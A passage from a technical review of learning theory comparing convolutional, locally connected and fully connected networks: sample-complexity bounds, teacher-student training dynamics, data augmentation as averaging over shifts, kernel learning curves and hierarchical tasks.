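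Those local networks had only one hidden layer. Wang and Wu (2024) showed in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* that deeper CNNs can combine distant inputs even though each filter is local. If each layer halves the number of positions, about $\log_2 d$ layers are enough to connect the first pixel to the last. They proved that such CNNs can learn sufficiently regular functions of a few pixels, however far apart, from $\tilde O(\log^2 d)$ examples. With 4,096 inputs and 400 training examples, their CNN learned both short-range and long-range functions of this kind, while a small FCN and linear regression overfitted.

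### A product of two sums

Wang and Wu also separated all three architectures on a single task. The inputs are $4d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the network has to predict

$$h(x) = \frac1d \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} \big(x_{2i-1}^2 - x_{2i}^2\big)\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} \big(x_{2d+2i-1}^2 - x_{2d+2i}^2\big)\Big)$$

from noisy examples, with very large values cut off. Both sums apply the same operation to every pair of neighbouring inputs, so the function suits a network with filters of width 2. The results are:

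- $\tilde O(\log^2 d)$ examples are enough for a CNN;
- an LCN needs $\Omega(d)$, and $\tilde O(d)$ are enough;
- an FCN needs $\Omega(d^2)$.

The lower bounds again come from symmetry. An LCN learns equally well if we swap the two inputs in any of its $2d$ patches, because each patch has its own filter. Each swap changes the sign of one term, so there are $2^{2d}$ possible combinations of swaps, and each noisy label gives only limited information about which is correct. A shared filter has this symmetry only if we swap the inputs in all patches at once, which leaves $h$ unchanged because both sums change sign. For the FCN, the rotation argument gives a lower bound of $d^2$.

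The LCN bound holds for SGD and Adam with all the usual starting weights, whereas the FCN bound requires SGD with Gaussian starting weights. The upper bounds are less realistic because they apply to the network that minimizes a training loss with a penalty on large weights, and Wang and Wu do not prove that gradient descent finds this network.

### A signal hidden in one of $k$ patches

In the tasks of Li and colleagues and of Wang and Wu, the label depends on sums over large parts of the input. Recognizing an object is more like finding a small pattern that can appear anywhere. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) models this with inputs made of $k$ patches of $d$ numbers each. A fixed but unknown signal $w^\star$ of norm 1 appears in one randomly chosen patch, with a plus or minus sign, and the label is that sign. Every patch also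 contains Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

All three networks have $k$ hidden units, whose outputs they add up. Each unit applies

$$\phi_b(z) = \operatorname{ReLU}(z-b) - \operatorname{ReLU}(-z-b),$$

which outputs zero if $z$ lies between $-b$ and $b$. With a suitable threshold $b$, this function removes the noise from empty patches and lets the signal through. The CNN's shared filter has $d$ weights, as does each of the LCN's $k$ filters, while every unit of the FCN has $kd$.

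For 64 patches of 27 numbers, the bounds come to the following if we ignore the noise level, constants and logarithms.

| Network | Weights in the filters | Examples needed | With $k=64$, $d=27$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | $d$ | at most $k+d$ | 91 |
| LCN | $kd$ | at least $kd$ | 1,728 |
| LCN | $kd$ | at most $k(k+d)$ | 5,824 |
| FCN | $k^2d$ | at least $k^2d$ | 110,592 |

The lower bounds happen to match the numbers of weights, but the proofs do not rely on counting weights. The factor $d$ appears because estimating a signal of $d$ numbers from noisy copies takes about $\sigma^2 d$ examples.

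An LCN must learn the signal separately in each of the $k$ patches. It learns equally well if we rotate each patch differently, so it must also be able to learn tasks in which the signal looks different at every position. In those tasks, learning the signal in one patch doesn't help with the others. Only one example in $k$ has the signal in any given patch, so $\sigma^2 d$ useful examples per patch require $\sigma^2 kd$ in total. Liang and colleagues used the same structure, with an informative patch at a random position, in the experiment where a CNN generalized and an LCN did not.

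For an FCN, a rotation can mix the patches together, so the signal at each position becomes an unknown direction in the whole $kd$-dimensional input space. Even if 63 of the 64 directions had already been learned, the last would only have to be perpendicular to them, so it could lie anywhere in a space of $1728 - 63 = 1665$ dimensions. Each position therefore needs about $\sigma^2 kd$ useful examples, for a total of $\sigma^2 k^2 d$. Locality removes the factor of $k$ that comes from finding out which inputs belong together, and weight sharing removes the factor of $k$ that comes from learning the signal again at every position.

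With a shared filter, every example helps to estimate the same $d$ numbers, which should take about $\sigma^2 d$ examples. The additional $\sigma^2 k$ in the CNN's bound comes from how Lahoti and colleagues analyze training, as two gradient steps on separate halves of the data. During the first step the threshold is zero, so all $k$ patches add noise to the shared gradient, and averaging it out takes about $\sigma^2 k$ examples. The filter then points roughly toward the signal. A positive threshold, which the analysis sets by hand, removes the contribution of the empty patches, and the second step recovers the signal almost exactly. The LCN's upper bound comes from the same procedure and matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms when $d$ is at least $k$.

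None of these theorems covers attention, but the symmetry argument extends to a ViT's patch embedding. With Gaussian starting weights and SGD, a ViT learns equally well if we rotate all patches in the same way, but generally not if we rotate each patch differently. Its first layer resembles the CNN's in this respect.

### What the bounds mean for real images

The figures of 91, 1,728 and 110,592 show how the requirements scale, but they are not estimates of real dataset sizes. All the bounds are proportional to $\sigma^2$, and all except the LCN's lower bound assume that $\sigma$ is at most about $1/\sqrt k$. At $\sigma^2 = 1/64$, the FCN's 110,592 becomes 1,728. The proofs of the upper bounds use a stricter limit, $\sigma \approx 0.00006$ for 64 patches of 27 numbers, at which a single example shows the signal almost perfectly.

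With so little noise, other terms in the formal theorems determine the bounds. Both lower bounds include a minimum of $40k$ examples, or 2,560 here. Some minimum proportional to $k$ makes sense for the LCN, because a filter can learn nothing about the signal until the signal has appeared in its patch. The CNN's corresponding minimum is 10 examples, so the benefit of weight sharing remains large. The theorems don't show a benefit from locality at this patch size, because the LCN's upper bound is at least $80k\ln(kd)$, or about 38,000 examples, far above the FCN's lower bound. They separate these two networks only for much larger patches.

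The hidden-signal task is closer to object recognition than earlier tasks, but it is still very simple. The signal always has the same shape and size and fits exactly into one patch, while real objects change shape, cross patch borders and appear alongside other objects. Lahoti and colleagues suggest future work on several simultaneous signals and on the role of depth in relating patches.

Background noise with equal variance in every direction gives an FCN no information about which directions to learn first. Photographs provide this information because a small fraction of the directions accounts for most of their variance, even after the data are rotated. An FCN can therefore do better on photographs than the Gaussian results suggest. FCNs trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images classify new ones far better than chance, even though the regression task with inputs of the same size requires more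 than two million examples.

Data augmentation weakens the comparison further. Many people train on shifted copies of each image, and shifts depend on the pixel grid, so training with augmentation no longer has the rotation symmetry. The lower bounds also concern a fixed level of error, so they do not show how quickly each network's error falls as the training set grows, or whether an FCN's error would eventually match the CNN's.

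## What weight sharing changes during training

Mori and Weber worked out exactly how the weights change during training in a simple model where a CNN student and an LCN student learn from the same convolutional teacher. To study locality, they kept the weight sharing and made the student's filters wider than the teacher's.

### A convolutional teacher and two students

An input has $P$ positions on a ring, and each position $p$ holds a list $x_p$ of $D$ Gaussian numbers, called features. This resembles a deep layer of a CNN, which has few positions but many channels. The teacher computes

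$$f^\star(x) = \sum_{p} g(\lambda_p), \qquad \lambda_p = \frac{w_0\cdot x_p + w_1\cdot x_{p+1} + \dots + w_{k_t-1}\cdot x_{p+k_t-1}}{\sqrt{k_t D}},$$

where $k_t$ is the width of its filter and $g(z) = \operatorname{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$ is a smooth S-shaped function that rises from $-1$ to $1$. The label is the teacher's output plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The CNN student has the same form, with a filter of width $k_s \ge k_t$. The LCN student has a separate filter for each position, and therefore $P$ times as many weights.

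Both students train by SGD on the squared error, with a new example at every step, so memorizing examples doesn't help either of them. Their error is the mean squared difference from the teacher's noise-free output. When $D$ is very large, this error depends only on a few overlaps between weight vectors. These overlaps follow differential equations in $\alpha = t/D$, the number of examples per feature. $D = 1000$ was large enough for simulations to match these equations.

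### An exact speed-up

If the features at different positions are uncorrelated, the two error curves satisfy

$$\varepsilon_{\text{LCN}}(P\alpha) = \varepsilon_{\text{CNN}}(\alpha).$$

With four positions, for example, the LCN needs 40,000 examples to reach the error the CNN reaches after 10,000, and this factor of four holds throughout training.

The factor arises because a shared filter's gradient sums contributions from all $P$ positions, while an LCN filter's gradient comes only from its own position. These contributions have the same average, so the shared filter makes $P$ times as much progress per example. Their random parts are nearly perpendicular when $D$ is large, so the variance of the noise also grows by a factor of $P$, not $P^2$. An LCN filter therefore accumulates as much progress and noise in $P$ steps as the shared filter does in one, so the identity holds at any step size,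 as long as both students use the same one.

If the LCN took steps $P$ times as large, it would make as much progress per step as the CNN, but the noise variance in each filter would be $P$ times as high, so it still would not catch up.

Lahoti and colleagues' bounds for a hidden signal also give the CNN an advantage that grows with the number of positions, but they do not determine constants or logarithmic factors. The exact speed-up applies to small networks that learn their filters, whereas sharing has no effect in some infinitely wide networks.

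### Filters wider than the teacher's

To learn the task, a CNN student needs a number of examples proportional to $D$ if its filter is as wide as the teacher's, and proportional to $D \log D$ if its filter is wider. Mori and Weber found this by solving the equations numerically for uncorrelated positions, with student filters at least two positions narrower than the ring. All these students share weights, so the difference comes from locality.

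Suppose the teacher's filter covers one position and the student's covers three. Up to a constant factor, the student can reproduce the teacher with any of three filters:

$$(w, 0, 0), \qquad (0, w, 0), \qquad (0, 0, w).$$

Shifted copies of the filter are equally good because the network sums its outputs over the whole ring, so moving the filter by one position does not change the total. Training has to settle on one of them.

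This is slow because of a mirror symmetry. Reversing the order of the positions leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the equations are symmetric between the first and third solutions. A randomly initialized filter's overlaps with these two solutions differ only by order $1/\sqrt D$. The student soon learns an even mixture of the two, which reproduces the teacher poorly, and the error stays on a plateau. The error would never leave this plateau if the initial overlaps were exactly equal.

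The mixture is unstable, however. A small difference between the two overlaps grows like $e^{\kappa\alpha}$ for some positive rate $\kappa$, so it becomes large when

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\, e^{\kappa\alpha} \approx 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{\ln D}{2\kappa}.$$

Multiplying by $D$ gives the number of examples, which is proportional to $D\log D$. The error then drops abruptly as the student converges to one solution. The middle solution is its own mirror image, so the student could reach it without breaking the symmetry, but for large $D$ it never did. With a filter of the correct width, there is only one solution and no plateau.

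The plateau also appeared with a teacher of width two and with correlated positions. It lengthens slowly as $D$ grows, since raising $D$ from a million to a trillion only doubles the logarithm. In this model, locality therefore saves a logarithmic factor, while weight sharing saves a factor of $P$. But $P$ stays fixed as $D$ grows, so the model does not cover inputs with many positions, for which other theorems give much larger savings from locality.

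### Correlated positions and noisy labels

In photographs, nearby positions have similar contents. Mori and Weber model this similarity with a single number $c$, the correlation between the same feature at any two positions. When $c$ is positive, the exact speed-up no longer holds. In one example with four positions, $c = 0.5$ and no label noise, the LCN learned faster than the CNN at the same step size.

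Correlation also affects the error that remains after long training. Because the labels are noisy, each example pushes the weights slightly in a random direction, and with a constant step size the error levels off above zero. For small steps, the remaining errors are

$$\varepsilon^\infty_{\text{LCN}} = \frac{P\,\eta\sigma^2}{\pi\sqrt{1+2T}}, \qquad \varepsilon^\infty_{\text{CNN}} = \varepsilon^\infty_{\text{LCN}} + \frac{c\,P(P-1)\,\eta\sigma^2}{\pi\sqrt{(1+T+Tc)(1+T-Tc)}},$$

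where $T$ is the squared length of each of the teacher's weight vectors divided by $D$. Neither formula depends on the width of the filters.

For $P = 6$, $c = 0.5$ and $T = 1$, the LCN's error is $6/\sqrt3 = 3.46$ in units of $\eta\sigma^2/\pi$. The CNN's additional term is $15/\sqrt{3.75} = 7.75$, which brings its error to 11.21, about 3.2 times the LCN's. The ratio is 1 without correlation, 2.1 at $c = 0.25$ and 4.5 at $c = 0.75$, and it approaches $P = 6$ as $c$ approaches 1.

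The difference arises because a shared filter repeats its error at every position. Let $\hat\lambda_p$ be the student's version of $\lambda_p$, and let $e_p = \hat\lambda_p - \lambda_p$ be the error at position $p$ before the nonlinear function. This error has variance $\eta\sigma^2/2$ in both networks. In the CNN, the same slightly wrong filter acts on similar inputs, so the errors at two positions have correlation $c$ and tend to add up. In the LCN, the filters are wrong in unrelated ways, so their errors partly cancel in the sum.

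### Tuned step sizes

Equal step sizes put the CNN at a disadvantage, because the remaining error is proportional to the step size and the CNN learns fast enough to use smaller steps. In the example with six positions, dividing the CNN's step size by 3.2 would lower its remaining error to the LCN's. According to Mori and Weber's equations, at equal step sizes the CNN's overlap with the teacher initially grows $P$ times as fast as the LCN's, regardless of the correlation. With the smaller step, it would still grow about 1.9 times as fast.

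Mori and Weber therefore also compared the students with separately tuned step sizes. For each correlation and length of training, they gave each student the constant step size that minimized its final error. The LCN then had the lower error after short training and the CNN after long training, in every setting with $c > 0$ that they tried. For the start of training, they derived that the two are equal when

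$$c \approx c_0\, \alpha,$$

where $c_0$ depends on the number of positions, the filter width, the strength of the teacher and the noise. This line also matched the numerical results for longer training. With four positions, filters of width one and $T = \sigma = 1$, the formula gives $c_0 \approx 0.24$. At $c = 0.5$, the CNN thus overtakes the LCN after about two examples per feature, when the LCN has seen only half as many examples as it has weights.

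The LCN leads early in training only because its initial weights give it a lower error. In the same setting, the untrained LCN has an error of 4.6 and the untrained CNN an error of 6.5, because the CNN's random outputs at different positions are correlated and add up. Both are worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 3.3. In Mori and Weber's approximation for early training, the CNN's error falls faster in every case they checked when both step sizes are tuned. Smaller initial weights would probably reduce the LCN's lead.

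Mori and Weber still found a speed-up without correlation, and a higher remaining error for the CNN with correlation, when they replaced the S-shaped function with a ReLU. But their model gives every pair of positions the same correlation, while correlations in photographs weaken with distance. Practitioners also often reduce the step size during training, which would lower the remaining error of both networks. The formulas are therefore good evidence that shared errors can add up, but a less reliable guide to how much this matters in practice.

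### The same saving from data augmentation

Weight sharing builds a symmetry into the network. Data augmentation instead trains an ordinary network on transformed copies of each example. Waber, Piccolo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* that the two methods can reduce the number of examples needed by the same amount.

Their inputs consist of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the teacher is

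$$f^\star(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt r}\sum_{k=0}^{r-1} \sigma\big(\langle \Pi^k w^\star, x\rangle\big),$$

where $w^\star$ is an unknown feature of length 1, $\sigma$ is now a fixed nonlinear function, and $\Pi$ shifts a list of numbers by $d/r$ places around a ring. The label thus depends on $r$ shifted copies of one feature. The feature extends over the whole input and none of the students has local filters, so the comparison is about symmetry alone.

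Waber and colleagues compared three students. The first shares one filter across all $r$ shifts, and the second has separate filters. The third is the second student trained with full augmentation, which averages the loss over all $r$ shifted versions of each example. A student succeeds when one of its filters reaches a fixed correlation, such as 0.5, with any copy of the feature. For $d = 2025$, a random filter starts with a typical correlation of about 0.02 with each copy.

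The number of examples depends on the information exponent $p$ of $\sigma$, which is the degree of the lowest term when $\sigma$ is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials. A higher exponent means a weaker signal at the start. For $p \ge 3$, ignoring logarithmic factors, the shared filter and full augmentation need $d^{p-1}$ examples, while separate filters without augmentation need $r\,d^{p-1}$. When $\sigma$ is purely quadratic, the requirements are $d$ and $rd$, but the students then recover only the space spanned by the copies, not an individual copy. The proofs require $r$ to grow more slowly than $\sqrt d$. The lower bounds apply to this form of SGD with the chosen step sizes, not to every algorithm.

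### Why averaging over shifts helps

Augmentation does not change the average gradient. A shifted input is as likely as the original and has the same label, so averaging over shifts leaves the expected loss, and therefore its gradient, as it was. It does reduce the random variation from one example to the next. If $h$ is any quantity computed from an example, such as one component of the gradient, its variance splits into two parts:

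$$\operatorname{Var}(h) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{orbit}]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(h \mid \text{orbit})\big].$$

The orbit of an example is the set of all its shifted versions. The total variation can be split into variation between orbits and variation within them. Averaging over all shifts removes the variation within orbits and leaves the mean unchanged. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) developed this view of augmentation as a way to reduce variance, and *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) describes it as a form of Rao–Blackwellization, the standard statistical technique of replacing an estimate with its conditional average.

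In Waber and colleagues' model, the match with weight sharing is exact. Shifting the input one way has the same effect on a filter's response as shifting the filter the other way:

$$\langle w, \Pi^k x\rangle = \langle \Pi^{-k} w, x\rangle.$$

Averaging a filter's loss over all shifted inputs is therefore the same, up to a constant, as sharing that filter across all shifts. With suitably scaled step sizes, every filter of the augmented student follows the same path as a shared filter with the same starting point.

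Without augmentation, the chosen step sizes give an unshared filter $1/r$ of the shared filter's average progress per example and $1/\sqrt r$ of its random movement. Over $r$ times as many examples, progress grows by a factor of $r$ and random movement by a factor of $\sqrt r$, so both match the shared filter's. Larger steps would speed up progress, but random movement would outweigh it.

### What augmentation costs

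Full augmentation processes $r$ shifted inputs for every example. It also needs more filters, because each filter learns to detect only one copy of the feature, usually the one most correlated with its random starting weights. Slightly more than $r\ln r$ filters, or about 172 for $r = 45$, are enough to cover every copy with high probability.

| Training method | Examples needed, up to logarithms | Filters that suffice for all 45 copies | Filter responses computed per example |
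|---|---|---|---|
| Shared filter | $d^{p-1}$ | 1 | 45 |
| Separate filters, full augmentation | $d^{p-1}$ | 172 | 7,740 |
| Separate filters, no augmentation | $45\,d^{p-1}$ | 172 | 172 |

The number of examples times the number of responses is the same in the last two rows. Augmentation therefore reduces the data needed but not the computation, whereas weight sharing reduces both.

*Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees* (2026) reduces this work by averaging over a fixed, sparse sample of transformations instead of all of them. Waber and colleagues leave open how the number of examples would change if an algorithm used only some of the shifts. Their loss is linear in the network's output, so the filters don't affect one another's gradients. With squared error they would, and the exact match might no longer hold.

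### Augmentation in practice

Many people apply one random transformation to each image every time it appears in training. When every image is new, this doesn't reduce the noise, because a randomly shifted new image is another new image. It can help only if the same images reappear with different shifts, so that the average builds up over time.

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) found this pattern when comparing ordinary transformers with equivariant ones, which have a symmetry built in. Augmentation made no difference to the ordinary transformer when it was trained for a single pass over the data. On small datasets, after thousands of training passes, augmentation made it as data-efficient as the equivariant transformer. When data was plentiful and both models used the same amount of computation, the equivariant transformer still performed better.

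Augmentation also doesn't guarantee that the trained network treats all transformed versions of an image alike. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), an ordinary model trained with augmentation failed a task with 12 orientations that an equivariant model solved. The ordinary model matched the equivariant one when its outputs were also averaged over the transformed inputs at test time. That result does not extend to networks with equivariant intermediate layers, because averaging the final output cannot reproduce those layers.

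In *Learning in the Machine*, Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019) trained small CNNs and locally connected networks (LCNs) on randomly shifted images. On handwritten digits, the best LCN reached 99.2% accuracy and the best CNN 99.3%. On CIFAR-10, shifts raised the LCN's accuracy from 64.7% to at most 73.2%, but they raised the CNN's from 67.1% to 77.4%, so the gap widened. The CNN could also benefit because its last layers were fully connected and did not share weights. Larger shifts made the LCN's filters at different positions more alike, as expected if augmentation partly replaces weight sharing.

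*Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* tested averaging more directly by putting several shifted copies of each image into the same batch. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer CNN reached 88.3% accuracy, and an LCN with one random shift per image reached 80.9%. Using four copies per image raised the LCN's accuracy to 82.9%, and using sixteen raised it to 85.0%. The shifts covered only nine positions along each axis, or 81 in total, so this was far from averaging over every shift of a 32×32 image.

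Averaging the LCN's weights worked better than averaging over images. In the same study, Pogodin and colleagues divided the positions in each layer into nine interleaved groups and set the filters within each group to their mean after every batch. This raised the LCN's accuracy to 87.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.7% to 61.7% on ImageNet, where the CNN reached 63.5%. They did not try sixteen copies per image on ImageNet, because training would have taken almost three months on their hardware.

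## Learning curves for local and hierarchical tasks

A learning curve shows how a network's error falls as its training set grows. The error is often roughly proportional to $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, so the curve is a straight line with slope $-\beta$ on logarithmic axes. One architecture can beat another by reaching every error with a fixed fraction of the examples the other needs, as the CNN did in Mori and Weber's model. This shifts the line sideways. It can also have a larger exponent $\beta$, so its advantage grows with the amount of data. Whether locality or weight sharing changes the exponent depends on the task and on whether the network learns its filters.

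### Very wide networks as kernel methods

Extremely wide networks are the easiest to analyze. A gradient step that corrects the output for an image $y$ also changes the output for another image $x$, in proportion to

$$\Theta(x,y) = \sum_{p} \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\, \frac{\partial f(y)}{\partial \theta_p},$$

where the sum runs over all weights $\theta_p$. In a very wide network each weight barely moves during training, so the derivatives stay at their initial values and $\Theta$ stays fixed. The network then behaves like a kernel method. A kernel is a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method predicts the label of a new input by combining the training labels according to these similarities. Researchers call $\Theta$ the neural tangent kernel, and they call this kind of training lazy, because the network fits the data without learning new features.

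Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, wrote down this kernel for networks with one hidden layer. Let $C$ be the kernel of a fully connected network, and let $p_j(x)$ again be the patch at position $j$ out of $J$. Then

$$K_{\text{LCN}}(x,y) = \frac1J \sum_{j} C\big(p_j(x), p_j(y)\big), \qquad K_{\text{CNN}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{J^2} \sum_{i,j} C\big(p_i(x), p_j(y)\big).$$

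The LCN's kernel compares only patches at the same position in the two images, while the CNN's kernel, which assumes average pooling, compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other.

### Locality sets the exponent

The teacher in this study is a sum of local functions, $f^\star(x) = \sum_j g(p_j(x))$, where $g$ is a random function of $t$ neighbouring inputs. A number $\alpha_t$ describes how smooth $g$ is, with larger values for smoother functions. The student is a kernel with patches of $s$ inputs and its own smoothness $\alpha_s$. If $s$ is at least $t$ and $\alpha_t \le 2(\alpha_s + s)$, the mean squared error falls as

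$$\varepsilon(n) \sim n^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha_t}{s}.$$

The exponent doesn't depend on the size of the whole input. If $s$ is smaller than $t$, the student cannot represent the teacher, and its error levels off above zero.

The formula follows because a kernel method fits low-frequency waves first, and with $n$ examples it can fit about $n$ of them. A patch of $s$ inputs has about $k^s$ waves with frequencies up to $k$, so $n$ examples reach a frequency of about $n^{1/s}$. The part of the teacher above frequency $k$ remains unlearned and has a strength proportional to $k^{-\alpha_t}$, so substituting $k = n^{1/s}$ gives an error proportional to $n^{-\alpha_t/s}$.

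With $\alpha_t = 1$, a student of width $s$ needs $2^s$ times as much data to halve its error. Favero and colleagues tested this with nine inputs and a teacher of width three. For students of widths 3, 5, 7 and 9, the predicted factors are 8, 32, 128 and 512, and the measured curves followed the predicted exponents. A student of width 9 sees the whole input, like an FCN, and the data it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs (the curse of dimensionality). On CIFAR-10, the error of local kernels also fell faster when the patches were smaller.

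The exponent depends on the student's width rather than the teacher's because a fixed kernel cannot adapt when only $t$ of its $s$ inputs matter together. In Mori and Weber's model, where the student learns its filters, excess width added only a logarithmic factor. Depth can also help. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025), infinitely wide CNNs can avoid the curse of dimensionality by adapting to the spatial scale of a local target.

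Weight sharing leaves the exponent alone. For every wave that the CNN's kernel has to fit, the LCN's kernel has to fit $J$ separate copies, one for each position. It therefore needs $J$ times as many examples to reach the same error:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{LCN}}(n) \sim \left(\frac{n}{J}\right)^{-\beta}.$$

From this, Favero and colleagues conclude that locality is the main source of the CNN's performance. This holds for the slope of the learning curve, but removing weight sharing would multiply the data requirement by $J$, which is 900 for 3×3 patches in CIFAR-10. At a fixed $n$, however, with 27 values per patch and $\alpha_t = 1$, the LCN's error would be only $900^{1/27} \approx 1.3$ times the CNN's.

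The formula for $\beta$ comes from a non-rigorous method from statistical physics and assumes uniformly distributed data. Favero and colleagues also gave a more rigorous derivation of an exponent that is independent of the input size, for kernel regression with a penalty on complicated functions, but they still assumed that the kernel's waves behave like Gaussian variables. Photographs are far from uniform. Their patches vary mainly in a few directions, so an exponent of 1/27 is probably too pessimistic for them.

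### What convolution, pooling and downsampling each save

*Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* (Misiakiewicz and Mei, 2022) gives sharper results for inputs of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The targets are polynomials that treat all positions alike and multiply only inputs from the same patch, such as $x_1x_2x_3 + x_2x_3x_4 + \dots$, with indices wrapping around. The table gives the order of the number of examples that five kernels need to learn such a polynomial of degree $r$, with patches of $q$ inputs and local pooling over $\omega$ neighbouring positions.

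| Kernel | Restriction | Examples needed | $d=30$, $q=10$, $\omega=5$, $r=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | none | $d^{\,r}$ | 27,000 |
| Image-wide filters, global pooling | weight sharing | $d^{\,r-1}$ | 900 |
| Patches, no pooling | locality | $d\,q^{r-1}$ | 3,000 |
| Patches, local pooling | both | $d\,q^{r-1}/\omega$ | 600 |
| Patches, global pooling | both | $q^{r-1}$ | 100 |

These numbers are counts of the products that the kernel has to include. There are about $d^{\,r}$ products of $r$ inputs. If all the inputs must lie in one patch, the first can be anywhere but each of the others has only about $q$ possible places, which leaves $d\,q^{r-1}$ products. Global pooling forces the coefficients at all $d$ positions to be equal and so divides the count by $d$. Misiakiewicz and Mei call the third kernel convolutional, but without pooling it is the kernel of a locally connected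 network, so its lower count comes from locality.

Locality saves a factor of $(d/q)^{r-1}$, while weight sharing with global pooling saves a factor of $d$ regardless of the degree. In the small example, sharing saves more (a factor of 30, against 9 for locality). With 1,024 inputs, patches of nine and degree 3, locality saves more (a factor of about 12,900, against 1,024 for sharing), and the gap widens as the degree increases.

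Pooling reduces the number of training examples needed by favouring functions that change little when the image shifts, so it can make other functions harder to learn. Misiakiewicz and Mei also tried a target in which the sign of each product alternates from one position to the next. The kernels without pooling learned it as easily as the original target, but local pooling made it harder to learn and global pooling made it impossible.

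Downsampling keeps only one of every few outputs after pooling. With a single layer, it doesn't reduce the number of training examples needed, at least for targets that vary slowly with position, as long as the kept outputs are no further apart than the pooling length. Misiakiewicz and Mei proved part of this result and checked the rest numerically. They suggest that downsampling might still help in deeper networks.

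### Infinitely wide networks in which sharing has no effect

Weight sharing can also make no difference. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) studies Bayesian networks, which average the predictions of all possible weight settings according to how well each fits the training data. With infinitely many channels, this is again a kernel method. The kernel is now the covariance, over random weights, between the outputs for two images.

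Suppose the network has no pooling, so that its last layer has a separate random weight $a_j$ for every position. Writing $h_j(x)$ for the feature at position $j$, the covariance is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(y)] = \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]\; \mathbb{E}[h_i(x)\, h_j(y)].$$

The output weights are independent and have mean zero, so every term with $i \neq j$ vanishes. Each remaining term involves only one position, and the random filter at that position has the same distribution whether or not other positions use it. The CNN and the LCN therefore have the same kernel and make the same predictions. With global pooling, all positions have the same output weight, so the terms with $i \neq j$ remain and weight sharing affects the kernel.

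On CIFAR-10, the best infinitely wide FCN had a test error of 41.1%. Locality reduced this to 32.9% with or without weight sharing, and sharing combined with pooling reduced it to 22.6%.

Ordinary CNNs can gain from weight sharing even without pooling. Novak and colleagues trained finite CNNs without pooling until they classified every training image correctly. With small gradient steps, the best test error was 33.3%, close to that of the infinitely wide network. With ReLUs and large steps, it was 24.8%. Locally connected networks (LCNs), which don't share weights, showed no such improvement over their infinitely wide versions, so Novak and colleagues attribute the gain to equivariance.

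*Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (2023) offers a possible explanation that applies to one-hidden-layer networks of finite width. During training, an FCN can only rescale its whole kernel by one number. An LCN can adjust one number for each patch, and a CNN can adjust one for each pair of patches. The CNN, unlike the LCN, can therefore learn which positions to compare.

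### A task built like a tree

The targets so far add up separate contributions from small patches. Objects in photographs also have a hierarchical structure, in which edges form an eye, and eyes and a mouth form a face. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model to study hierarchical tasks. It generates a sequence from a single symbol at the top of a tree. Random rules replace this symbol with a group of symbols, then replace each of those with another group, and so on for $L$ levels. Each level has $v$ different symbols, and each symbol has $m$ equally likely rules.

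Here is a small case with pairs, two levels, three symbols per level and two rules per symbol:

```
A → D E  or  F D          D → 1 2  or  3 1
B → E F  or  D F          E → 2 2  or  1 3
C → F E  or  E D          F → 2 1  or  3 3

              A
            /   \
          D       E
         / \     / \
        1   2   1   3
```

The learner receives only the bottom row, 1 2 1 3. Each pair has exactly one possible parent symbol. The pairs 1 2 and 3 1 are synonyms because both come from D, so swapping one for the other never changes the symbols higher up.

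Suppose the task is to predict the last number of the sequence from the first three. Counting which last numbers follow each first pair gives these proportions:

| First pair | Hidden symbol | Last number is 1 | Last number is 2 | Last number is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 or 3 1 | D | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 2 or 1 3 | E | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 1 or 3 3 | F | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Synonyms have identical rows, so the learner can sort the six pairs into three groups without seeing the letters. It can then replace each pair with the name of its group, which halves the length of the sequence. It can repeat the procedure one level up.

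Cagnetta and colleagues first trained networks to identify the top symbol. Deep networks needed about $n_c m^L$ examples, where $n_c$ is the number of classes. The correlations become detectable at about the same number. With eight classes, eight symbols, eight rules per symbol ($m$) and three levels of pairs ($L$), that is 4,096 examples out of 16.8 million possible sequences. Two-layer FCNs needed a sizeable fraction of all possible sequences. Deep FCNs did about as well as deep CNNs, so the task required depth but not locality or weight sharing. It also required feature learning, since deep networks in the lazy regime failed even when their connections matched the tree.

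Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) have since proved that a deep CNN can learn such tasks from roughly $m^L$ examples (*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*). The proof is for a network whose filters match the tree and whose layers are trained one at a time. It does not show that shallow networks need more examples.

Weight sharing doesn't help with the first stage of this classification task, at least in a simplified version with one gradient step. In the small tree, the top symbol can't be C if the first pair comes from D, and it can't be B if the second pair comes from D. A shared filter averages these unrelated clues, which weakens the signal as much as it reduces the noise. In Mori and Weber's model, by contrast, all positions push a shared filter in the same direction on average.

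### Rules learned once and used everywhere

Weight sharing helps when a network can learn a rule where it is easy to detect and apply it where it is hard to detect. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) showed this for last-symbol prediction in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*.

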